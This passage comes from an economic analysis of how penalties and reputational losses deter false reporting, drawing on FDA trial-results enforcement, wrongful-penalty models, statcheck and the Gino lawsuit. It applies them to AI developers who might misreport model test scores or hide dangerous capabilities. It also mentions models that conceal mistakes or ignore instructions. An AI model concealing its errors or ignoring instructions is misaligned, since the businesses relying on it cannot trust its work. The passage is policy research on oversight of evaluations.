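The FDA has since become more active. It announced that on March 30, 2026 it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. In November, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency's latest letters had gone to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October. The FDA had previously warned Duchesnay of potential noncompliance over a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

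The next table combines these figures with the warning counts in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) and the penalties listed on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page.

| Step | How many |
|---|---|
| Trials covered by the reminders of March 2026 | More than 3,000 |
| Preliminary notices, which ask for voluntary correction | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
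| Formal notices of noncompliance | 8 from 2021 to April 2026, and 2 more in October |
| Fines on the FDA's list | None |

The FDA issued ten formal notices for 3,000 overdue trials, or one for every 300. That ratio overstates enforcement, because the 3,000 excludes trials whose sponsors missed the deadline but posted results later. None of the notices led to a fine. Even if each had led to a full year of fines at the maximum rate, or $5.5 million, the expected fine for leaving a trial unreported would have been only about $18,000.

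A sponsor can also escape the fine after the FDA catches it. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice. If it then sends a formal one, the sponsor has 30 days to correct the violation before it risks a fine. The sponsor could therefore hide a bad result for years, post it when the formal notice arrived and keep whatever it had earned in the meantime. Apart from any loss of reputation, its S would be close to zero, and raising the daily fine or the chance of a notice would do little to increase it. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* also mentions a penalty of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, which is a small sum for a drug company.

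DeVito and colleagues run a public website, updated daily, that names each overdue trial and its sponsor, so finding suspects isn't the main obstacle. In the chain from suspicion to penalty, the early links are strong, but the fourth, in which an authority acts, has almost always failed, partly because the law is complex. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* reports that the FDA has to examine its files on each trial to establish whether the duty applies. The agency estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results, while an independent tracker put the share at 21.5%.

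Both figures are below the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019. Reporting may have improved without any fines, but the three figures are based on different definitions, and sponsors of older trials have had longer to report their results.

### Why many sponsors complied anyway

Almost two-thirds of the trials in the 2019 study had results, even though the expected fine was negligible. Other things being equal, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside industry and government had. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. If a small sponsor had a 20% chance of reporting on time, twelve times the odds would give a large one about a 75% chance. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time.

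DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and good internal procedures explain part of the difference. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, blame most failures on missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibility. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results far too often. Lawyers for the industry have a reason to prefer the innocent explanation, but the poor record of universities and government bodies, which have no drug sales to protect, supports it. Among trials that missed the deadline, though, those run by companies were more likely than others to stay unreported. The companies may have concealed the results deliberately, or they may simply have abandoned the products.

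One small group of trials complied fully. Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared trials of neuropsychiatric drugs from before and after the 2007 law in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and all 41 of the later ones. The FDA hadn't fined anyone in that period either. But the companies had submitted these trials to the FDA to get their drugs approved, so the regulator already had the results, much as the Danish tax authority already had figures from employers. The companies also needed the FDA's goodwill. The comparison is small, and journals and the public were demanding more openness in the same years, so the law may not account for all of the improvement.

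The same comparison included 29 earlier trials without a positive result. Companies left 10 of them unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. They published all six later trials without a positive result, one with a misleading interpretation. The law seems to have stopped companies from leaving such trials unpublished, but six trials are too few to show whether it made companies more truthful in what they published.

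The FDA could also test whether reminders work without fines. Till Bruckner, founder of TranspariMED, which campaigns for the release of trial results, expects the March messages to bring out hundreds of missing results because similar prompts worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the agency to start imposing fines. A reminder can help a sponsor who forgot, but a sponsor who is hiding a result learns only that the FDA has noticed. Letters had no measurable effect on the American paper mills. The National Institutes of Health can make a more credible threat because it can withhold research grants. It has sent over 300 letters of potential noncompliance to the organisations it funds, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

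### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have compliance staff and outside lawyers, as large drug companies do, so they will probably file most required documents on time. A missing document is also easy to notice, as the Midas Project showed when it compared OpenAI's system cards with OpenAI's framework. But a developer could file every document on time and still misreport a score. Clinical trials provide much less evidence about false results than about filing, because nobody has checked the posted figures against the original data on a large scale.

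The paper mills' response probably carries over well to AI developers. There are so few frontier developers, and almost no past cases to judge p by, that each would study the first case closely. If the authority lost a case, every developer could lower its estimate of p at once.

Wealth and expert advice can also reverse the effect of an expected inspection. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (2001), by Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian, describes an experiment in which the state of Minnesota told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. People on low and middle incomes then reported more income than a comparison group, but the richest reported less. One explanation is that wealthy people and their advisers treat an audit as a negotiation, so they start with a low figure. The richest group was small, so its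 result may be partly chance. But an AI developer that expects an inspection might similarly spend more on lawyers and careful wording than on better tests.

The weak effect of severity on street crime is a poor guide to how severity affects these companies. A longer sentence for burglary mostly adds years in the distant future, and a thief may not know what the sentence is, whereas a company's directors can get a written estimate of the fine before they approve a report. Criminologists also tend to study the effect of making harsh sentences harsher, while California's fine is too small to deter the hypothetical developer even if punishment were certain.

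Researchers will struggle to settle these questions with experiments on developers. Suppose a regulator chose two of five developers at random for extra inspections, and those two then reported more honestly than the other three. There are ten ways to choose two developers from five, so even if the inspections had no effect, the regulator would have a one in ten chance of picking the two most honest. It could learn more by randomly choosing which of each developer's many reports to inspect, although a developer that knew about the scheme might become more careful with all of them.

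## What weak tests and false accusations cost

The calculations so far assume that only false reports lead to a penalty. But an authority that inspects more reports will also wrongly accuse more honest developers, for example by mistaking a muddled log for a doctored one. Such accusations are unfair, and they weaken deterrence by making honesty less profitable.

### The rule with errors

The wrongful sanction rate, q, is the probability that an honest report ends in the same penalty, S, as a false one. An honest developer then expects a profit of V − qS instead of V, while a dishonest one still expects V + g − pS. Misreporting therefore pays when

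g > (p − q)S

and the smallest sanction that deters is g/(p − q). Polinsky and Shavell give an equivalent formula and credit the idea to the economist Ivan Png, who published it in 1986. It treats the two kinds of error alike. One more percentage point of wrongful penalties weakens deterrence exactly as much as one more percentage point of guilty developers who escape.

With p at 5% and q at 1%, the sanction needed to deter the invented developer rises from $6 billion to $7.5 billion. An honest developer would still expect to lose $75 million on each report, a quarter of what it would gain by lying. If it published ten such reports a year, it would expect to lose $750 million, about 14% of its operating profit, and would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one wrongful penalty.

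Wrongful penalties also weaken the case for very high fines, because a good-faith exemption no longer fully protects honest developers. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if people dislike risk, the best fine may be much lower, since honest people usually far outnumber offenders and all of them risk being wrongly fined.

### Why a larger fine can't spare the honest

If the authority sets the sanction just high enough to deter, an honest developer's expected loss is

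qS = qg/(p − q) = g/(L − 1)

where L is the likelihood ratio, p/q. In the example L is 5, which gives $300 million divided by 4, or $75 million. The fine has dropped out of the formula. What honesty costs depends only on the gain from lying and on how well the evidence separates false reports from honest ones. At L = 2, an honest developer expects to lose $300 million, as much as a liar gains. At L = 10 it expects to lose $33 million. At L = 1 no fine deters at all.

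Doubling the number of investigations without changing their quality would raise p to 10% and q to 2%. The sanction could then fall to $3.75 billion, but the honest developer would still expect to lose $75 million. A fine above the minimum would increase that loss.

We can derive the 1% as we did the 5%, by following the chain from suspicion to penalty. The figures for honest reports, like those for false ones, are illustrative.

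| Link | False report | Honest report | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone looks behind the report | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| The evidence shows an apparent discrepancy | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
| An investigator concludes that it was deliberate | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| An authority acts | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| The penalty survives challenge | 70% | 55% | 1.3 |
| All five | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.1 |

L is the product of the ratios in the last column. Looking behind reports has a ratio of 1, so doing it more often doesn't change L. But if clear logs cut the share of honest reports with an apparent discrepancy from 30% to 10%, L would rise to about 15 and the honest developer's expected loss would fall to $21 million.

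### When wrongful penalties leave deterrence intact

Economists disagree about whether wrongful penalties weaken deterrence. *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) argues that they don't when the mistake is about identity rather than about the act. If a speed camera misreads a car's speed, a driver who keeps to the limit may get a fine anyway, and so has less reason to keep to it. If the camera misreads number plates, drivers may get a fine for someone else's speeding. Careful and reckless drivers face that risk equally, so it doesn't change what either of them gains by slowing down.

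Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, replied with an example. If a criminal has a 50% chance of paying a $50 fine, the fine deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the crime. If an innocent person also has a 10% chance of paying for an act that never happened, the fine deters only those who would gain less than $20. The threshold is also $20 when the court mistakes one person for another. Guilty and innocent people then both face the extra 10%, which alone would leave the threshold at $25, but each wrongful conviction also lets the real offender go free, reducing the chance of a correct conviction to 40% in their example.

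Lando had considered this effect and thought it small. Even if courts convicted one wrong person for every ten offences, and 30% of those cases would otherwise have led police to the real offender, correcting every mistake would raise the chance of punishment by only three percentage points. The two sides mainly disagree about how often a wrongful conviction lets off someone whom the police would otherwise have caught.

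For developers the dispute hardly matters, because a test report carries its developer's name and an authority is unlikely to fine the wrong company. Its mistakes will be about whether the report was misleading and whether anyone knew. Mistaken identity matters more inside the company. Suppose managers can't tell which engineer discarded the inconvenient test runs, and each team member has a 1% chance of being blamed for a colleague's cheating. An engineer with a $1 million job and a 5% chance of being found out still loses an extra $50,000 on average by cheating. If blaming a colleague lets the culprit escape, reducing the 5% to 4%, the expected loss falls to $40,000.

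### Judicial errors in the laboratory

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the effects of both kinds of error on 192 students in Milan. In the main version of their game, each student had €10 and could steal €10 from someone else. Any student who was punished paid a €10 fine, but thieves kept the stolen money even if they were fined.

In the first study, 48 students played under several sets of rules. When every thief was punished and no innocent student was, 29.2% stole. That rose to 81.3% when half the thieves escaped punishment, and to 86.5% when every thief was punished but so were half the innocent students. The difference between these two error conditions was larger in the second study, where the other 144 students made one choice each. There, 75.0% stole when half the thieves escaped punishment, and 91.7% stole when half the innocent students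 were punished.

Wrongful fines may have done more damage because people who dislike risk mind losing their last €10 more than they enjoy gaining a second €10. The researchers tested this by changing how much money people started with. When people started with nothing under the rule that let half the thieves escape, 94.4% stole. When they started with €20 under the rule that fined half the innocent, 77.8% stole. The gap between the two rules had reversed, so resentment of injustice probably didn't cause it. For a large developer, the two errors should matter about equally, because a gain of $300 million hardly changes its wealth.

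Each error in the game was so large that it raised theft's average gain from zero to €5. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but it can't show how executives would respond if q rose from 1% to 2%.

### How many flags are right

An authority that can't read a developer's logs may rely on statistics to choose which reports to question. Suppose an outside tester re-runs a published test once, and honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The difference between two honest scores then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. If the tester flags every report that is more than 9.3 points below the new score, it will flag 5% of honest reports (the false positive rate) but only 20% of reports from developers that lowered their score by 4.5 points (the test's power).

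Suppose the tester checks 1,000 reports, of which 100 are false. It flags 20 of the false reports and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct. A stricter test, with 8% power and a 1% false positive rate, flags 8 false reports and 9 honest ones, so 47% of its flags are correct. The table shows what would happen if an authority penalised every flagged report.

| | First test | Stricter test |
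|---|---|---|
| False reports flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Honest reports flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 47% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 8 |
| Smallest sanction that deters | $2.0 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Honest developer's expected loss per report | $100 million | $43 million |

The stricter test more than halves the burden on honest developers, but it requires a sanction more than twice as large. If the law capped the sanction at $2 billion, the stricter test would add only $140 million to the expected cost of a false report, and lying would be profitable. A legislature that caps fines may therefore have to choose between a test that harms many honest developers and one that deters too few dishonest ones.

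The share of flags that are right also depends on how common lying is. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports were false, the first test would flag 2 of them and about 50 honest ones, so 4% of its flags would be right. The sanction needed to deter lying would still be $2 billion, because it depends only on the test's power and false positive rate. If that sanction deterred every developer, all 50 or so flags would be wrong. Once the authority realised this, it would be reluctant to keep penalising flagged developers, and lying would become profitable again. Customers might also stop taking flags seriously, so a flag would do less damage to the reputation of a developer that had lied. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* (Mungan, 2017) makes a similar argument about criminal records, which carry less stigma when courts often convict innocent people.

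The 9.3 points are a tolerance for chance variation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a tolerance in a simulated marketplace where AI agents wrote product listings. The platform could see complaints but not whether a listing was true, and some satisfied customers complained by mistake. When the penalty grew with every complaint, making it severe enough to deter liars also hurt honest sellers. The researchers therefore penalised only complaints above the level that honest sellers normally attracted, which left honest sellers unharmed. With test reports, however, a developer that knows the limit is 9.3 points can lower its score by a few points with little risk.

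### The statcheck reports of 2016

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, ran a program called Statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and posted an automatic report on each one on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Statcheck reads the statistical results in a paper, recalculates each p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect) and flags any that don't match the published value. According to Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, the scan covered almost 700,000 results. Hartgerink's earlier research suggested that about half of psychology papers had at least one such error, and that one in eight had an error that affected its conclusions.

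In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), the German Psychological Society objected that authors could not check or answer a statcheck report before it became public. A false flag was also hard to remove, the society complained, and the author's reputation had suffered by the time it was gone. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, found that the program could not handle corrected p-values. Researchers make such corrections when, for example, they run many tests or the data break a test's assumptions, so statcheck could flag authors for taking this precaution.

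In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, Hartgerink (2016) answered that authors received an email when a report appeared and could comment on it. One bug had caused results to be misread in 151 of 50,845 papers, and Hartgerink was scanning the papers again to correct such mistakes. Some authors had found real errors thanks to the reports, and one called the project a "great service".

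The two sides also disagreed about how accurate the program was. Its developers estimated in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) that, depending on its settings, it caught 85.3% to 100% of inconsistencies and passed 96.0% to 100% of consistent results. They also found that corrected p-values did not explain the high error rates in psychology. But Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design*, cites a re-analysis by Schmidt in which the program caught only 52% of inconsistencies.

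Even a low false positive rate can flag many error-free papers when each paper contains many results. The scan covered about 14 results per paper. If the program wrongly flagged 4% of correct results, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 44% of error-free papers. At 0.5%, it would flag 7%. The true shares were probably lower, because mistakes tend to cluster in papers with unusual ways of reporting. A system card with 100 scores, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, would have a 63% chance of at least one, again assuming independence.

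A mismatch is also weak evidence of intent. If half of all papers contain one, most are probably accidental. An AI developer that mistyped a score would get the same flag as one that changed it on purpose.

### How honest developers protect themselves

A developer's simplest protection against wrongful penalties is to publish less. Suppose the results of an optional test would earn the invented developer $50 million in extra business from reassured customers. If an honest report costs $75 million in expected penalties, the developer will keep the results to itself or not run the test. Polinsky and Shavell explain that people take less part in an activity when it may bring them a wrongful penalty. They also mention Png's remedy, a subsidy for taking part. The state could pay $75 million for each report, whether true or false, which would leave the gain from lying unchanged. Legislatures are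 unlikely to pay rich companies for this, but they might reduce the burden more cheaply, for example by giving a developer time to correct a voluntary report before any penalty applies.

Developers may also become too cautious. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied laws that rely on vague words such as "reasonable". A company that takes more care reduces the damages it would have to pay if held liable. Since it may escape liability anyway, it discounts that benefit, which encourages it to take too little care. But extra care also makes the company less likely to be held liable at all, which encourages it to take too much.

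In symbols, let x be the risk that the company takes, H(x) the harm it causes, and F(x) the chance that a court holds it liable and makes it pay for that harm. At the level of risk that is best for society, a little more risk changes the company's profit at the rate

(1 − F)H′ − F′H

where H′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with x. If the result is negative, the company will be more careful than society would want, and if it is positive, it will be less careful.

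The same thing can happen with test reports. Suppose that a developer can make an adequate effort to bring out a model's abilities for $20 million, with a 2% chance that a court will wrongly find the effort deficient. Spending $60 million would produce the same score but better paperwork, and would cut that chance to 1%. With a $1 billion penalty, the $20 million test costs $40 million on average, including the penalty, and the $60 million test costs $70 million, so the developer chooses the $20 million test. With a $7.5 billion penalty, the averages are $170 million and $135 million, so the developer spends the extra $40 million purely on legal protection.

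Calfee and Craswell conclude that multiplying penalties by 1/p is right only in special cases, such as an all-or-nothing choice. Otherwise the multiplier should often be smaller, and sometimes less than one. Changing a 62% score to 42% is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the full multiplier suits it. How many attempts to allow a model on each task is a question of degree, and the full multiplier could make developers waste a great deal on it. But if courts judged test quality almost at random, extra care would not protect developers, and they might take less of it.

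A developer can also protect itself by exaggerating the danger. Authorities are unlikely to punish a company for calling a safe model risky, so a developer with ambiguous results may report the most alarming interpretation. That could delay the release of a useful model. If every developer did this, readers could no longer tell serious warnings from defensive ones.

### When the accused sues

People who point out suspicious results take risks too. In 2021 the behavioural scientists who write Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, told Harvard they had evidence of fraud in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino, then a professor at its business school. Harvard investigated and placed Gino on leave, and the bloggers then summarised their evidence in four posts (Simmons, 2024, *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*). Gino, who denies the allegations, sued Harvard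 and the bloggers for $25 million in August 2023.

A judge dismissed the defamation claims 13 months later. Byrne (2024), in *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*, called the ruling a major setback for the lawsuit. By then supporters had given more than $378,000 towards the bloggers' legal costs. While waiting for the decision, Data Colada explained that if the judge let the claims continue, the next stage would be discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

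These accusers kept writing about the case despite the suit. The suit made Harvard's 1,288-page report public, and Simmons used it to compare the original data for one study with the published version. He concluded that the bloggers had correctly worked out how someone had altered the data. Another of the bloggers was still writing about the case in July 2026 (Simonsohn, 2026, *Metadata Falsificada*). Harvard had revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, and in early November 2026 the judge ruled for the university on all eight claims against it (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one of them, a breach of contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

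These accusers were established academics with many supporters. Less secure researchers may have watched the case and kept quiet about their own suspicions, and nobody can count how many did. If a small watchdog had a 5% chance of being sued over each accusation, and a lawsuit would likely cost it $400,000, it would expect to lose $20,000 per accusation, while the public would get most of the benefit.

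If fear of defamation suits stopped a quarter of all accusations against AI developers, p would fall to 3.75% and q to 0.75%. The fine needed to deter misreporting would rise from $7.5 billion to $10 billion. With that higher fine, honest developers' expected loss would still be $75 million, because L would still be 5. Defamation law helps them only if it discourages weak accusations more than strong ones.

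American law favours accusers who show their evidence. The ACLU argued in *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) that the Constitution protects statements of opinion as long as speakers share the facts behind them. The Midas Project could rely on that protection when it compared OpenAI's public documents. An employee who has seen confidential logs may be unable to publish the facts, and would then have a weaker defence despite having better evidence.

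### What to do with a flag

An authority or watchdog that receives a suspicious report can question the developer privately, open an audit, publish an accusation or impose a penalty. Let s be the probability that the report is false, B the benefit of the response if it is false, and C the harm the response does if the report is honest. The response is worthwhile when sB > (1 − s)C, or equivalently when s > C/(B + C). The amounts in the table are illustrative.

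| Response | Harm if honest (C) | Benefit if false (B) | How likely the flag must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask privately | $0.1 million | $5 million | 2% |
| Open an audit | $5 million | $45 million | 10% |
| Publish an accusation | $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
| Penalise | $2 billion | $100 million | 95% |

A flag from the first test above is right 31% of the time, which justifies a private question and an audit but not a public accusation. Each step can strengthen or weaken the case for the next. We can track this using odds, meaning the number of false reports for each honest one. Before any test, the odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A false report is four times as likely to be flagged as an honest one, so a flag raises the odds to 4 to 9.

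Suppose 60% of honest developers can explain the gap, but only 20% of dishonest ones can invent a convincing excuse. Failing to explain it is then twice as likely for a dishonest developer (80% against 40%), which raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. Suppose an audit then finds that the logs contradict the report, and that this is ten times as likely when the report is false. The probability rises to 90%. An email ordering staff to delete results might also be ten times as likely when the report is false, which would raise the probability to 99%. On these figures, a public accusation should wait for the audit, and a penalty should wait for proof of intent. Multiplying the odds in this way works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the developer tested one version of the model and kept the logs of another, that one mistake could explain both the flag and the contradictory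 logs.

Asking privately can work well for honest mistakes. Since the beginning of 2017, the publisher PsychOpen has run statcheck on every research article it accepts and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. The program can still be wrong, but a false flag now takes some of an author's time without harming their reputation. A dishonest developer, though, could respond to a private question by deleting its logs. When an authority asks the question, it should also order the developer to preserve its logs and set a deadline for the answer.

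Publishing may be the only option for outsiders who have no power to audit, but they can still choose what to claim. To show that two documents disagree, they only have to quote both accurately, and any reader can check the quotations. Showing that a developer lied requires evidence of what its staff knew.

Authorities can also match the size of a penalty to the strength of the evidence. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, found that American defendants who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicted defendants. Judges may already reduce sentences when they doubt a defendant's guilt.

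In the worked example, suppose that investigators find strong evidence of intent, such as that email, in 3% of false reports and 0.1% of honest ones. The remaining penalties, for 2% of false reports and 0.9% of honest ones, rest on weaker evidence. If the authority penalised only the strong cases, L would be 30, and an honest developer's expected loss would fall from $75 million to about $10 million. But the sanction would have to rise from $7.5 billion to $10.3 billion to deter a lie worth $300 million. If the law capped the sanction at $7.5 billion, lying would raise a developer's expected penalty by about $218 million, so the lie would still be profitable.

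## How much a developer loses in reputation when exposed

With a 5% chance of sanction for a false report and a 1% chance for an honest one, the hypothetical developer must face a loss of $7.5 billion to be deterred. California's fine accounts for $1 million of that. Almost all the rest would have to come from R, the profit a company loses because customers, investors, suppliers and staff trust it less. Economists have estimated R for hundreds of companies that misled investors, and it was much larger than the legal penalties. But they have found little or no loss of reputation when the victims had no dealings with the company, as is usually true of people at risk from a dangerous AI model.

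### Splitting up a fall in the share price

When news of a fraud breaks, the share price falls for several reasons at once. Investors correct a price that false figures had inflated, and they allow for fines and lawsuits. They also expect lower profits in future, because customers will want better terms and lenders will charge more. Only the last of these is a loss of reputation. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists calculate it as a remainder:

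R = fall in value − correction of the inflated price − legal penalties

The fall in value here excludes any movement in the market as a whole.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) illustrates the correction with a company that has $100 of assets in its accounts and a market value of 1.5 times that, or $150. If its managers overstate the assets by $10, the market value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, it falls back to $150. That $15 loss isn't a penalty, because an honest company would never have gained the $15.

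The economists studied all 585 US enforcement actions for false accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. Fines and class-action settlements averaged only $23.5 million per company. Regulators fined just 47 of the companies, and the median fine was $890,000. For the 384 companies with enough data, they estimated the correction by multiplying each company's largest write-off during the proceedings by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

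| Part of the fall in value | Total for 384 companies | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | $37.4 billion | $1.00 |
| Fines | $5.0 billion | $0.13 |
| Class-action settlements | $8.6 billion | $0.23 |
| Loss of reputation | $101.5 billion | $2.71 |
| Whole fall | $152.5 billion | $4.08 |

For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $0.36 came from legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Karpoff and colleagues put the reputational loss at over 7.5 times the legal penalties, though their totals give a slightly lower figure, 7.46.

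Much of the fall in share price came before any penalty. The event that first drew regulators' attention, most often the company's own admission of an accounting problem, cut the share price by an average of 25% in one day. The regulators' first public action cut it by about another 10%.

Even losses of this size deter fraud only if exposure is fairly likely. Suppose a company gains the full dollar of inflated value and, if exposed, loses that dollar plus another $3.08. If p is the probability of exposure, fraud pays when (1 − p) × $1 is more than p × $3.08, that is, when p is below about 25%. If the invented developer's $300 million gain were the inflated value, exposure would cost it $1.2 billion in total, about a sixth of the loss needed to deter it.

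### Doubts about the estimate

Because R is a remainder, it includes any error in the other terms. It also includes costs that have little to do with trust, such as the time managers spend on the investigation. Karpoff and colleagues found that the loss of reputation was still more than five times the legal penalties when they estimated the correction using a market-to-book ratio 50% higher. A more serious worry is that managers may falsify accounts because their company is already failing, so that some of the fall reflects the failure. About half of the 384 companies collapsed or left the stock market during the proceedings. But the survivors lost even more reputation, $3.83 per dollar of inflation, which counts against this explanation.

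Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, point out that American cases become public in stages, often over several years, so adding up the share price falls at each stage may miss some leaks and pick up unrelated news. They also cite research by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits, perhaps because the sample included milder cases. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2017), in *Proxies and databases in financial misconduct research*, checked commonly used databases against 1,243 detailed case histories and showed that results can depend on which database researchers use.

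Journals may also prefer to publish large effects. In *Financial Crime and Punishment*, De Batz and Kočenda (2023) combined 480 estimates from 111 studies of how share prices respond to news of financial crime. The average fall over the days around the news was 4.8%, or 2.1% after correcting for publication bias. They describe the published effect as exaggerated more than threefold, which fits their daily figures (1.8% before correction and 0.5% after) better than these totals. Both totals cover the whole fall in share price, so the reputational part would be smaller still. However, accounting fraud brought larger falls than other offences, so it would be wrong simply to divide the 2008 estimate by two or three.

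All these studies cover only companies that were caught or accused. De Batz and Kočenda cite an estimate that US authorities catch and punish 3.5% of false financial statements. A sudden collapse attracts regulators, so the known cases may include too many of the frauds that hurt investors most. If so, a company exposed for a typical lie would lose less than the average in these studies. That average could also be too low, if the companies with the most reputation to lose are the best at hiding their frauds.

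The 2008 sample also leaves out investigations that regulators dropped, so it can't show what an honest company loses in a false alarm. For AI developers, that loss could be large. In the illustrative chain of probabilities used earlier, an apparent discrepancy is found in 24% of false reports and 12% of honest ones. If customers reacted before intent was proven, an R of $2.5 billion would be enough to deter the invented developer ($300 million divided by 0.12, the difference between the two rates). But an honest developer would then expect to lose $300 million on every report, as much as a liar gains.

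### When the victims are strangers

Polluters seem to lose little reputation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the research, which has the same title, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first reports of an allegation reduced share values by 1.69% on average. Without the cases that first became public at settlement, the reputational loss was about a fifth of the total and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

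Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result with the original data and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases, even though public concern about the environment has grown since 2000.

Armour and colleagues could compare both kinds of victim under one regulatory system. Until about 2011, British financial regulators normally said nothing about a case until it was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together, so investors learned everything on one day. British law also made a later class action very unlikely. The researchers began with 341 announcements from 2001 to 2011 and kept the 40 that involved listed companies and had no leaks, unclear compensation or other confusing news. In 26 cases the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage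 products or delaying bad news. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering.

| Average share of company value | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Loss of reputation | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

The fines were somewhat larger when outsiders were the victims, at 0.19% of company value against 0.13%, yet investors hardly reacted to these cases. The economists also found that companies whose misconduct had clearly raised their profits lost no more than the others, so the fall is unlikely to reflect merely the end of a profitable abuse.

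The paper's headline figure, a reputational loss nearly nine times the fines, comes from an average loss of 1.41% of company value and average fines of 0.15% across all 40 cases. When compensation is added to the fines, the payments average 0.27% and the loss is only about five times as large. The sample is also small. When the economists put back the less clean cases, for a total of 80, the average fall in value for harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests.

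Fourteen cases are too few to show that companies lose no reputation when they harm outsiders. Given the spread of the results, the true loss could be nearly 2% of company value. Environmental violations provide stronger evidence because there were far more of them, and they also suggest little or no loss of reputation.

### Overstated abilities and understated dangers

Customers punish a company that cheats them because they expect it to cheat them again. Someone whose bank sold them an unsuitable mortgage product will distrust its next offer, but a bank's failure to check for money laundering doesn't change the service its customers get, so they have little reason to leave.

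The same difference applies to test reports. If a developer inflates its model's score on programming tasks, a software company that paid for the model gets less than it expected. It may demand a discount, run its own tests before renewing, or switch to a competitor. If the developer instead hides the model's ability to help someone make a weapon, the software company still gets the model it wanted. It may be better off, since an honest report might have led to filters that sometimes blocked its legitimate requests.

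Some dangers do threaten customers. A model that conceals its mistakes or ignores instructions can ruin the work of the business using it, so a developer that understated those problems would be cheating its buyers. Volkswagen's false emissions results deceived drivers who had paid for a clean car, as well as harming people who breathed the fumes. Customers could also plausibly infer that a developer willing to lie about weapons would lie about reliability, though the studies found little sign that customers of polluters and careless banks reasoned this way.

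Investors are another exception. If a listed developer hid a test result that would have delayed a product, people who bought its shares would have paid too much. The British study counted late announcements to the market as harm to investors, so shareholders might punish a false safety report even if customers didn't care. They would probably react less to a danger that threatened the public but not the company's profits.

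In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulatory penalties should be much higher when the victims are outsiders, because reputational damage does little to deter misconduct in those cases. For AI, this would mean the highest fines for hiding dangers to the public and lower ones for exaggerating a model's abilities.

### Meta and the Llama 4 ranking

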